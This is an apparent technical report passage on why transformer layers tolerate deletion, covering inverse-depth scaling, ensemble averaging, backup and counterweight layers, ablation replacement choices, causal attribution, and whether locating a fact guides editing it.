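If the squared error falls as 1/L, where L is the number of layers, going from 32 layers to 31 raises it by about 3 per cent, and halving the depth doubles it. For small errors, the loss grows with the squared error, so the part of the loss that depth can reduce should also fall as 1/L.

Real layers all process the same text and probably share some mistakes. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, derive a formula that allows for this:

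squared error = C + (A − C)/L

A is the average squared error of a single layer, and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. Averaging can't remove C, because the layers share it. Shared errors therefore make each layer even easier to lose. If A is 1 and C is 0.2, going from 32 layers to 31 raises the squared error by only 0.4 per cent, and halving the depth raises it by 11 per cent.

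These figures assume that the remaining estimates still average to t. But a transformer adds its layers' outputs, so each layer would have to write t/L plus a small error, and deleting one leaves the sum short by t/L. With uncorrelated errors, the expected squared error becomes

(|t|² + (L − 1)σ²) / L²

If |t|² is 10σ² and L is 32, the deletion raises the error by 28 per cent instead of 3.

The final normalisation can correct this through the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda described. It enlarges the remaining contributions by about 32/31, which brings their sum back to t. The correction is incomplete if the stream also contains other material, such as the token's original encoding, because the estimates then make up too small a share of the stream.

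### Three ways of using depth

After Veit and colleagues proposed the ensemble view for image networks, *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested whether parallel branches could replace depth. A 14-layer network with ten branches per block misclassified 6.42 per cent of small photographs, compared with 6.37 and 6.61 per cent for two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer network with 23 branches did worse, at 7.37 per cent, so some sequential depth still helped. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016), Littwin and Wolf found that longer paths in the ensemble gradually become more important during training.

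For language models, Liu and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- Compositional assembly: each layer builds more abstract features from those of earlier layers.
- Procedural assembly: the layers move the stream in small steps along a smooth path, as a numerical solver does with a differential equation.
- Ensemble averaging: the layers do similar work with different errors, which partly cancel.

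Under compositional assembly, simple tokens should stop changing early, and a deeper network should add new kinds of processing. In the other two regimes, each layer of a deeper network should make a smaller change.

To compare these predictions, Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turned the residual stream on about 2 million tokens of web text. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees and the middle layers by roughly 26 degrees. About 99.6 per cent of tokens followed this pattern. The other tokens stopped changing early, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Across Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the model's number of layers. Qwen2.5 and OPT models gave similar results.

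Growth of the residual stream alone would not produce this pattern. If layers added unrelated vectors of equal length, doubling the depth would reduce the average turn by about 29 per cent, not by half.

Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers are not in the compositional regime, but they acknowledge that their measurements can't reveal the function of individual layers. An angle measures only how far a layer turns the residual stream, and a layer that combines two facts could turn it as far as one that refines an estimate.

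They also found that neighbouring layers wrote in nearly unrelated directions. Successive steps on a smooth path should point in similar directions, so this finding favours averaging over procedural assembly.

### The fit to Chinchilla losses

To find out how loss depends on depth, Liu and colleagues fitted this formula to results from the Chinchilla models:

loss = a/m^α + b/L^β + c/D^γ + E

Here m is the width of the residual stream, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can remove. Excluding the 40 points with the highest losses, mostly from early in training, left 203 for the fit. The fitted depth exponent β was 1.2 ± 0.3. Counting only the layers between the first and the last gave 1.1 ± 0.2, closer to the predicted value of 1.

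The formula's predictions differed from the measured losses by 0.4 per cent on average, but that accuracy does not show that the depth term is right. Wider Chinchilla models are also deeper, with depth growing roughly as m^0.67, so a depth term with an exponent of 1 looks much like a width term with an exponent of 0.67. The two can be separated only with models that depart from this trend. The size of the uncertainty in β is also unclear. When Liu and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of the data, β averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, far below the standard error of 0.3.

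In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general mechanisms determine the exponents, while data and architecture change only the coefficients. Their formula fitted both the Chinchilla and Pythia losses well with β fixed at 1. These fits show that the data are compatible with inverse depth scaling, but they don't test whether another exponent would fit better. The Pythia fit estimates three coefficients from six models, and Liu and Gore call its evidence on width and depth less conclusive. In a third family, Farseer, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so no fit can separate their effects.

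### Teacher and student networks

Procedural assembly can also produce a power law, so Liu and colleagues trained small networks in which they controlled the regime. A fixed 128-layer teacher turned random inputs into probability distributions, and they trained students with 6 to 48 layers to reproduce them. The networks had residual connections, MLPs and a final normalisation, but no attention. The teacher's residual stream followed a smooth path when all its layers had the same weights, and something like a random walk when the layers had independent random weights.

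The theory predicts a different exponent for each case. A student following a smooth path in L steps makes an error of about 1/L² at each step. If these errors are independent, they add up to about √L · 1/L² = 1/L^1.5, and squaring this gives a loss proportional to 1/L³. A student can't follow a random walk this way, so each layer approximates the teacher's whole transformation and contributes an error of about 1/L. These errors add up to about √L · 1/L = 1/√L, and squaring this gives a loss proportional to 1/L.

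The experiments largely matched these predictions. The exponent stayed close to 1 with independent teacher weights and, once training had converged, approached 3 with shared weights.

Liu and colleagues then gave each student block a second MLP so it could estimate the midpoint of a step before taking it. This makes a numerical solver more accurate on a smooth path but should not help averaging. The exponent rose to about 4 when the teacher's weights were shared and stayed near 1 when they were independent. Running the same comparison in language models would test which regime they are in more directly than fitting an exponent does.

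But before training converged, students on the smooth path also had an exponent near 1. The exponent stayed near 1 for longer when the teacher's distributions were sharply peaked, as next-token distributions often are. Liu and colleagues reject procedural assembly for language models because it predicts an exponent of 3 after convergence. Their formula has a separate term for training data, but that term removes the effect of incomplete training only if the effect is the same at every depth.

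Updates pointed in more similar directions from layer to layer in students with a smooth teacher than in the other students, but the angles between them were still far from zero. Nearly unrelated update directions in a language model are therefore only moderate evidence against a smooth path.

### Other routes to the same exponent

An exponent near 1 can arise in other ways. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proves that very deep residual networks approach a smooth limit during training, with an error of order

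1/L + 1/√(LM)

where M is the number of units, such as neurons or attention heads, in each layer. When the second term dominates, the squared error falls as 1/L. The layers follow a smooth path on average while their random differences cancel, which combines procedural assembly with averaging. Chizat's result concerns the distance from an infinitely deep network, though, not the loss of a language model.

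Layers can also produce a power law when each one builds on the output of the one before. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, studied simplified transformers that infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. These models use linear attention, which lacks the softmax that lets ordinary attention focus on a few tokens. Each layer acts like one step of gradient descent, and the depth exponent depends on the data. When Peng and colleagues trained similar models on seven data distributions, the exponents ranged from 1.12 to 3.31. The lowest is well within the uncertainty of the Chinchilla fit, although these models learn strong patterns in their first few layers and need more depth for weak ones.

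Peng and colleagues also suggest that layers in real models might average because softmax attention can pick out the relevant examples directly, which lets each layer attempt the whole task. They gave models ordinary softmax attention and a task that requires averaging the labels of the two examples most similar to a query. The exponent was close to 1 for every data distribution they tested.

In Peng and colleagues' main model, however, every layer receives the same unchanging examples, and the model is designed to average the layers' answers. The experiment shows that such a network can learn to use averaging, but not that an ordinary transformer does. Versions closer to ordinary transformers gave similar curves, but Peng and colleagues say the mechanism may still not operate in full language models.

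We also can't tell from the exponent whether layers correct each other. If neighbouring layers' errors had a correlation of −0.2 and all other pairs were independent, the squared error would be about 0.6σ²/L. This changes the coefficient but not the exponent, so inverse depth scaling is compatible with the opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found.

### Layers that do different jobs

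Averaging can't explain the whole network. Deleting the first layer usually destroys a model's predictions, and the large turns at both ends of the network suggest that the layers there do specialised work. Averaging also can't explain circuits that span several layers. In the name-completion circuit, for example, some heads prepare the input for others, so averaging their outputs would not complete the task.

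Liu and colleagues therefore allow for groups of layers with different functions, with averaging within each group. As evidence, they gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled the encoding of the landmark's name. They then restored the original residual stream at one position and one layer at a time. The probability of "Seattle" recovered when they restored the stream at the landmark's name in earlier layers or at "downtown" in later layers.

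Restoring the stream at any of several layers within each region worked, which they interpret as redundant computation. But restoring the stream at one layer also restores what all the earlier layers wrote at that position, so many layers could pass this test even if each made a unique contribution. The result also comes from one sentence, because the five smaller models they tried rarely predicted "Seattle" even without scrambling.

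If such groups of layers exist, the harm from deleting a layer depends on the size of its group, not on the depth of the network. Removing one layer from a group of four raises that group's averaged error by a third, while removing the only layer that does a job leaves nothing to average. This could explain why some deletions severely damage arithmetic while most do little harm.

### Whether averaging explains the cost of deletion

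Liu and colleagues describe averaging across layers as inefficient yet robust, which suggests that it supports part of each main explanation. As in wasted depth, additional layers bring little benefit, since going from 32 layers to 64 removes only half of the remaining depth-limited error. As in backup computation, the network easily tolerates the loss of a useful layer. But under averaging, no layer is idle, and none takes over when another is removed.

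Earlier results in this report allow a rough check on how much averaging explains. Kapl and colleagues' standard 24-layer model had a loss 0.05 lower than a 12-layer model of the same width. If halving the depth doubles the depth-limited loss, that loss is about 0.05 in the 24-layer model. Going from 24 layers to 23 should then raise the loss by about 0.002, which raises perplexity by about 0.2 per cent. Garcia's deletions of middle layers from GPT-2-Medium, which also has 24 layers, raised perplexity by 5 to 6.5 per cent, more than 20 times as much. The models and texts differ, but a gap this large suggests that deleting a trained layer does much more than remove one estimate from an average.

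The missing share of t could explain some of the difference. Copying one layer over another would test this, because it keeps the sum near t while counting one estimate twice. In a 32-layer network with uncorrelated errors, the copy should raise the squared error by about 6 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for deletion without rescaling in the earlier example. Garcia's results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern, since layers 11 and 12 can replace each other but deleting layer 11 does substantial damage, although the results for Qwen3-8B do not fit it.

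Another test would be to delete one middle layer and slightly enlarge the outputs of the others to compensate. If the model tolerates deletion mainly because of averaging, this should remove much of the remaining damage.

### Distinguishing averaging from backup

Averaging does not require later layers to change their outputs after a deletion. Their outputs will change somewhat because they read an altered stream, but the changes should not tend to restore the answer. Holding those outputs at their values in the intact model should therefore make little difference to the damage, whereas it should make a larger difference if the layers act as backups.

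Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed later layers' contributions only slightly, as averaging predicts. Averaging alone can't explain robustness in the Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested, where holding fixed the heads that responded to an ablation made the damage worse. Those experiments ablated selected heads on one task, however, and whole layers could behave differently.

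Removing several layers at once provides another test of averaging. If the remaining estimates still average to t and their errors are uncorrelated, removing k of L layers raises the squared error by a fraction k/(L − k). In a 32-layer network, removing 1, 4, 8 or 16 layers raises it by 3, 14, 33 or 100 per cent. Each further removal adds more error than the one before, but without the sudden jump expected when a layer and its backup are both missing.

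Under averaging, it should not matter which layers are removed, as long as they do the same job. Removing any two of 32 would raise the error by 6.7 per cent, slightly more than the 6.5 per cent expected from adding their separate effects. Su and colleagues found much larger interactions, strongest between nearby layers. If layers form groups that each do a different job, that could explain the effect of distance, because nearby layers would more often share a job. Gromov and colleagues found that, without further training, the loss jumped once they had removed enough layers. Averaging alone doesn't predict that jump, which could come from lost backups or from unfamiliar inputs to the remaining layers.

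## What deletion results say about the function of a layer

Interpretability researchers often delete a layer to support claims of the form "layer 20 does X". The table uses fact recall as the example of X and shows what a small or large drop in factual accuracy would mean under each explanation.

| Layer 20 in the intact model | After a small drop | After a large drop |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Layer 20 does not recall facts. | Later layers probably relied on a constant that layer 20 adds. |
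| One of many layers whose work averages out | Layer 20 does a small share of the recall. | Only a few layers share the job. |
| Working, with a backup that switches on | Layer 20 may do all of the recall. | The backup is too weak on these prompts, and layer 20 does something that recall needs. |
| Working, with a counterweight | Layer 20 supports the answer, but a later layer cancels most of that support. | Layer 20 supports the answer much more than the counterweight opposes it. |

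Under three of the four explanations, layer 20 contributes to recall even though deleting it does little harm. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from a small effect that a layer has no role, unless other evidence rules out those three explanations. The mistake may be worst for the most important components, which McGrath and colleagues warn are more likely to withstand ablation.

A large effect from deleting a layer does not prove that the layer performs the lost function. Deleting the first layer, for example, ruins factual recall along with everything else. This is weak evidence that the first layer stores facts, since later layers may recall them and fail only because the deletion has changed their input.

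### Which layer gets the credit

When one layer can do the work of another, it is unclear which is responsible for an output. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible layer is the one that had the effect in the intact model or the ones that compensate after an ablation. They suggest using the theory of actual causation, which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern set out in a 2016 book.

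The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. This test wrongly rules out Suzy's throw, because the bottle would have broken without it. Under Halpern's definition, we can hold other facts as they actually were, including the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. No facts we could hold fixed would make Billy's throw a cause in the same way.

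The same reasoning applies to the second of the three invented networks, in which layer A adds 1.0 to the answer's logit and layer B adds 0.8 only if A is missing. Suppose the model answers correctly exactly when the two layers add more than 0.5 in total. Deleting A leaves 0.8 from B, so the model still answers correctly. Deleting A while holding B at its original value of 0 leaves a total of 0, so the model answers incorrectly. A therefore produced the original answer, although it was not necessary for it.

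In overdetermination, by contrast, both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. The equivalent in a network is two layers that each add 0.8 whether or not the other is present. Deleting one doesn't change the answer, even with the other held at its actual value, because that value is enough on its own. Under Halpern's 2016 definition, the pair is a cause, and each layer is part of that cause but not a cause by itself. Ensemble averaging extends this to many layers, where a cause is a minimal set of layers whose joint removal changes the answer.

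The definition does not distinguish a backup from a counterweight. In the third invented network, A adds 1.0 and B subtracts 0.8, and the answer survives as long as the total stays above −0.1. When A alone is deleted, B also falls to 0, so the total is 0 and the answer survives. When A is deleted and B is held at −0.8, the answer fails. A therefore counts as a cause again, even though B did not take over any of its work.

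Ordinary deletion directly tests whether a layer is necessary, which is what someone pruning a model needs to know. To explain what produced an output, other components must be held fixed during the deletion. Both tests measure effects on particular outputs, so a general claim about a layer's function requires the same result across many prompts.

### What partial repair does to circuit searches

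A common way to find a circuit is to ablate components one at a time and keep those whose removal hurts performance on the task. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair harms such searches less than it might seem. The goal is only to determine whether each component belongs in the circuit, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Suppose we keep every head whose ablation causes a loss of at least 0.1 logits, and later components restore 70 per cent of each loss. Ablating a head with a direct effect of 2.0 still causes a loss of 0.6, so we keep it, while we exclude a head with a direct effect of 0.02 with or without self-repair.

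The argument fails for borderline components. After the same 70 per cent repair, deleting a head with a direct effect of 0.2 has a net effect of only 0.06, so the search drops that head, yet it would keep a weaker head with a direct effect of 0.12 and no repair. The argument also fails where repair is complete or excessive, which Rushing and Nanda think may happen on narrow tasks or with certain methods.

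Whole middle layers are harder to rank by importance than heads, because deleting one often has about the same effect as deleting another, as in Garcia's deletions from GPT-2-Medium. Modest differences in repair could easily change the ranking.

### Gradient estimates and cancelling effects

Testing every component by ablation takes a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient of the answer's logit:

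estimated effect = (z′ − z) · gradient of the logit with respect to z

Here z is the component's output and z′ is its replacement. The gradient sums the effects along every path from the component to the logit. If the component raises the logit by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 1.0 through a later layer, the estimate is zero and the component looks irrelevant.

AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes a correction for this called GradDrop. It repeats the gradient calculation, blocking gradients through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the opposing effect, the estimate recovers the direct effect of 1.0.

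GradDrop suits counterweights better than dormant backups, because a backup that does nothing in the intact model has no opposing effects to separate. It identified the backup heads in GPT-2 small poorly when applied only to the intact model. Gong and colleagues then applied it before and after removing the primary heads and ranked the other heads by the change. Its AUC rose to 0.938, almost matching that of their full ablations. The gradients were accurate enough, but the first attempt had not measured the damaged model.

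### The choice of replacement value

Rushing and Nanda advise keeping an altered model close to its normal states. They suggest holding the normalisation constant, changing a component's output along only some of its routes to later components, or avoiding zero ablation. In Pythia-160M, zero-ablating one head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been contributing positively to that logit.

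Mean ablation is usually less disruptive, but it can also go wrong on individual prompts. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.1 on a true statement and 1.9 on its false partner, and its average over the dataset is 2.3. Setting the neuron to 2.3 on the true statement is a dose of 3 on the scale of Ahmad and colleagues, which means the ablation triples the signal it was meant to remove.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing the output with whichever constant does the least harm:

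optimal effect = minimum over a of E[loss(model with z = a, intact model)]

E is the average over prompts, and the loss measures how far the altered predictions are from the intact ones. The constant a is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one. Zero, mean and resample ablation also insert values that do not depend on the current prompt, but on average they do at least as much harm as the best constant. Li and Janson attribute the extra harm to spoofing, in which the inserted value makes the model treat the prompt as if it were a different one or conflicts with information from other components.

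One study compared ways of replacing the outputs of heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. It used counterfactual ablation as a reference. This method replaces a component's output with the one it produces for the same sentence with different names, so little besides the name information changes.

| Replacement | Optimal effect as a share of this effect (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
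|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson found that, for the median component, almost nine-tenths of the effect of zero ablation came from setting the output to zero rather than from losing the information it carried. The measured effect of deleting a layer may be inflated in the same way, although they did not test whole layers in that experiment.

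The choice of replacement also changes how good a known circuit looks. Under the other replacements tested, automated searches found smaller circuits for this task with 84 to 85 per cent less error than the circuit researchers had mapped by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less error.

Finding the constant requires some training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's average output and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. This takes little compute for one layer but a lot for a search over every combination of layers.

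Optimal ablation guards against overestimating a layer's role but can still underestimate it. Later components can compensate for the missing layer and hide the effect of removing it. The constant that replaces the layer's output can also do part of the layer's job. If layer 20 adds the same useful vector on every prompt, optimal ablation can leave that vector in place and show no effect.

### Finding a fact and editing it

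If deletion or a similar test shows where a model stores a fact, editing that layer should be a good way to change the fact. Researchers have tested this mostly with causal tracing, the scramble-and-restore technique from the Space Needle experiment in the previous section. Unlike ablation, which tests whether a component is needed, causal tracing tests whether restoring it is enough to recover the correct answer.

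Researchers usually scramble the subject with random noise. Li and Janson used an optimal constant instead and got sharper results in GPT-2 XL. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the answer's probability, compared with a peak of 20.2 per cent using noise. For groups of five layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0 per cent with noise to 1.7 per cent with the constant.

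Even locating a fact precisely within a model may not show which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could complete correctly. They used ROME, a method that alters the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They applied it at nine layers and compared its success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

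ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But even across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variance.

Hase and colleagues also tried an ablation closer to layer deletion, setting the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero in five neighbouring layers at a time. The damage had almost no correlation with the success of edits at those layers.

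Their proposed explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," so an edit in one layer can override what the model has gathered in others. They found this surprising because they expected later layers to depend strongly on where information enters the residual stream. It is somewhat less surprising given experiments in which language models tolerate swaps of neighbouring layers. A successful edit at layer 20 also does not show that layer 20 held the fact before the edit.

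*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In both, causal tracing, gradient estimates and MLP ablation largely identified the same layers as important. The correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in layers well past those that scored highly in tracing. Agreement between localisation methods therefore doesn't guarantee that they identify the best layer to edit.

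*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence in favour of tracing. In Gemma 3, editing the layers chosen by tracing beat editing the last three layers on four of five measures. But the largest gain was from 70.9 to 75.0, and the last three layers are a weak baseline. Hase and colleagues had found that editing a fixed early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

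Localisation can also change with the wording of a prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20 of the same model, depending on the phrasing. This is only one fact, and tracing usually led to a similar region, but it is a reason not to attach a fact to a single layer. Researchers still use causal tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, uses it to select a run of neighbouring layers in each of six models.

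### Checking a claim about a layer

Suppose deleting layer 20 lowers the margin between the right answer and a plausible wrong one by 0.3 logits on factual prompts. The steps below, whose results are invented, test what layer 20 contributes. They hold the final normalisation at the scale it has in the intact model, so that rescaling can't compensate for the deletion.

1. Compare the direct and total effects. Layer 20's direct effect on the margin is 1.2, so it is not idle, and later components must have offset 0.9 of the loss. A direct effect near zero would have excluded very little, because layer 20 might still prepare material for later layers or be a dormant backup itself.

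2. Hold later layers at their intact outputs, one or a few at a time. Holding all of them would only reproduce the direct effect. With layer 24 held, the loss rises from 0.3 to 1.0, which averaging alone can't explain. Readings of layer 24 show that its contribution went from −0.1 to 0.6 after the deletion. Only 0.1 of this change was lost opposition, so a released counterweight is not the main explanation either.

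3. Vary the replacement value and the strength of the signal. Replacing layer 20's output with its average or with an optimal constant also costs about 0.3, so the unfamiliar zero did not cause most of the loss. This check matters more when a deletion has a large effect. If the damage disappears with a suitable constant, the layer was not supplying information specific to each prompt. Running layer 20 at half strength then tests how layer 24 responds. A proportional response would give a contribution of 0.25, while a switch with a lower threshold would leave it at −0.1.

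4. Delete the suspected backup too. Deleting layer 24 alone raises the margin by 0.1, but deleting both layers lowers it by 0.9, far more than the separate effects predict. Errors can compound without a backup, so the experiment needs controls. One is to delete layer 20 with a different layer that disturbs the output about as much as layer 24 does. Another is to measure the damage on unrelated text. When Gong and colleagues removed the primary name heads and the suspected backups, predictions on unrelated text changed less than when they removed random heads instead of the backups (a KL divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.24). Testing every pair in a 32-layer model would take 496 joint deletions, so it helps to choose suspects in step 2.

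5. Repeat the tests on other tasks and phrasings. If arithmetic and grammar depend on layer 20 just as much, "recalls facts" is too narrow a description. If the result holds for only one way of asking, the description is too broad. The tests should include answers that the model writes out, not only multiple-choice questions.

If the controls in step 4 do much less damage and only factual prompts are affected in step 5, the evidence supports the claim that, on these prompts, layer 20 contributes 1.2 logits to the answer's margin and layer 24 can supply about half of that when layer 20 is missing.
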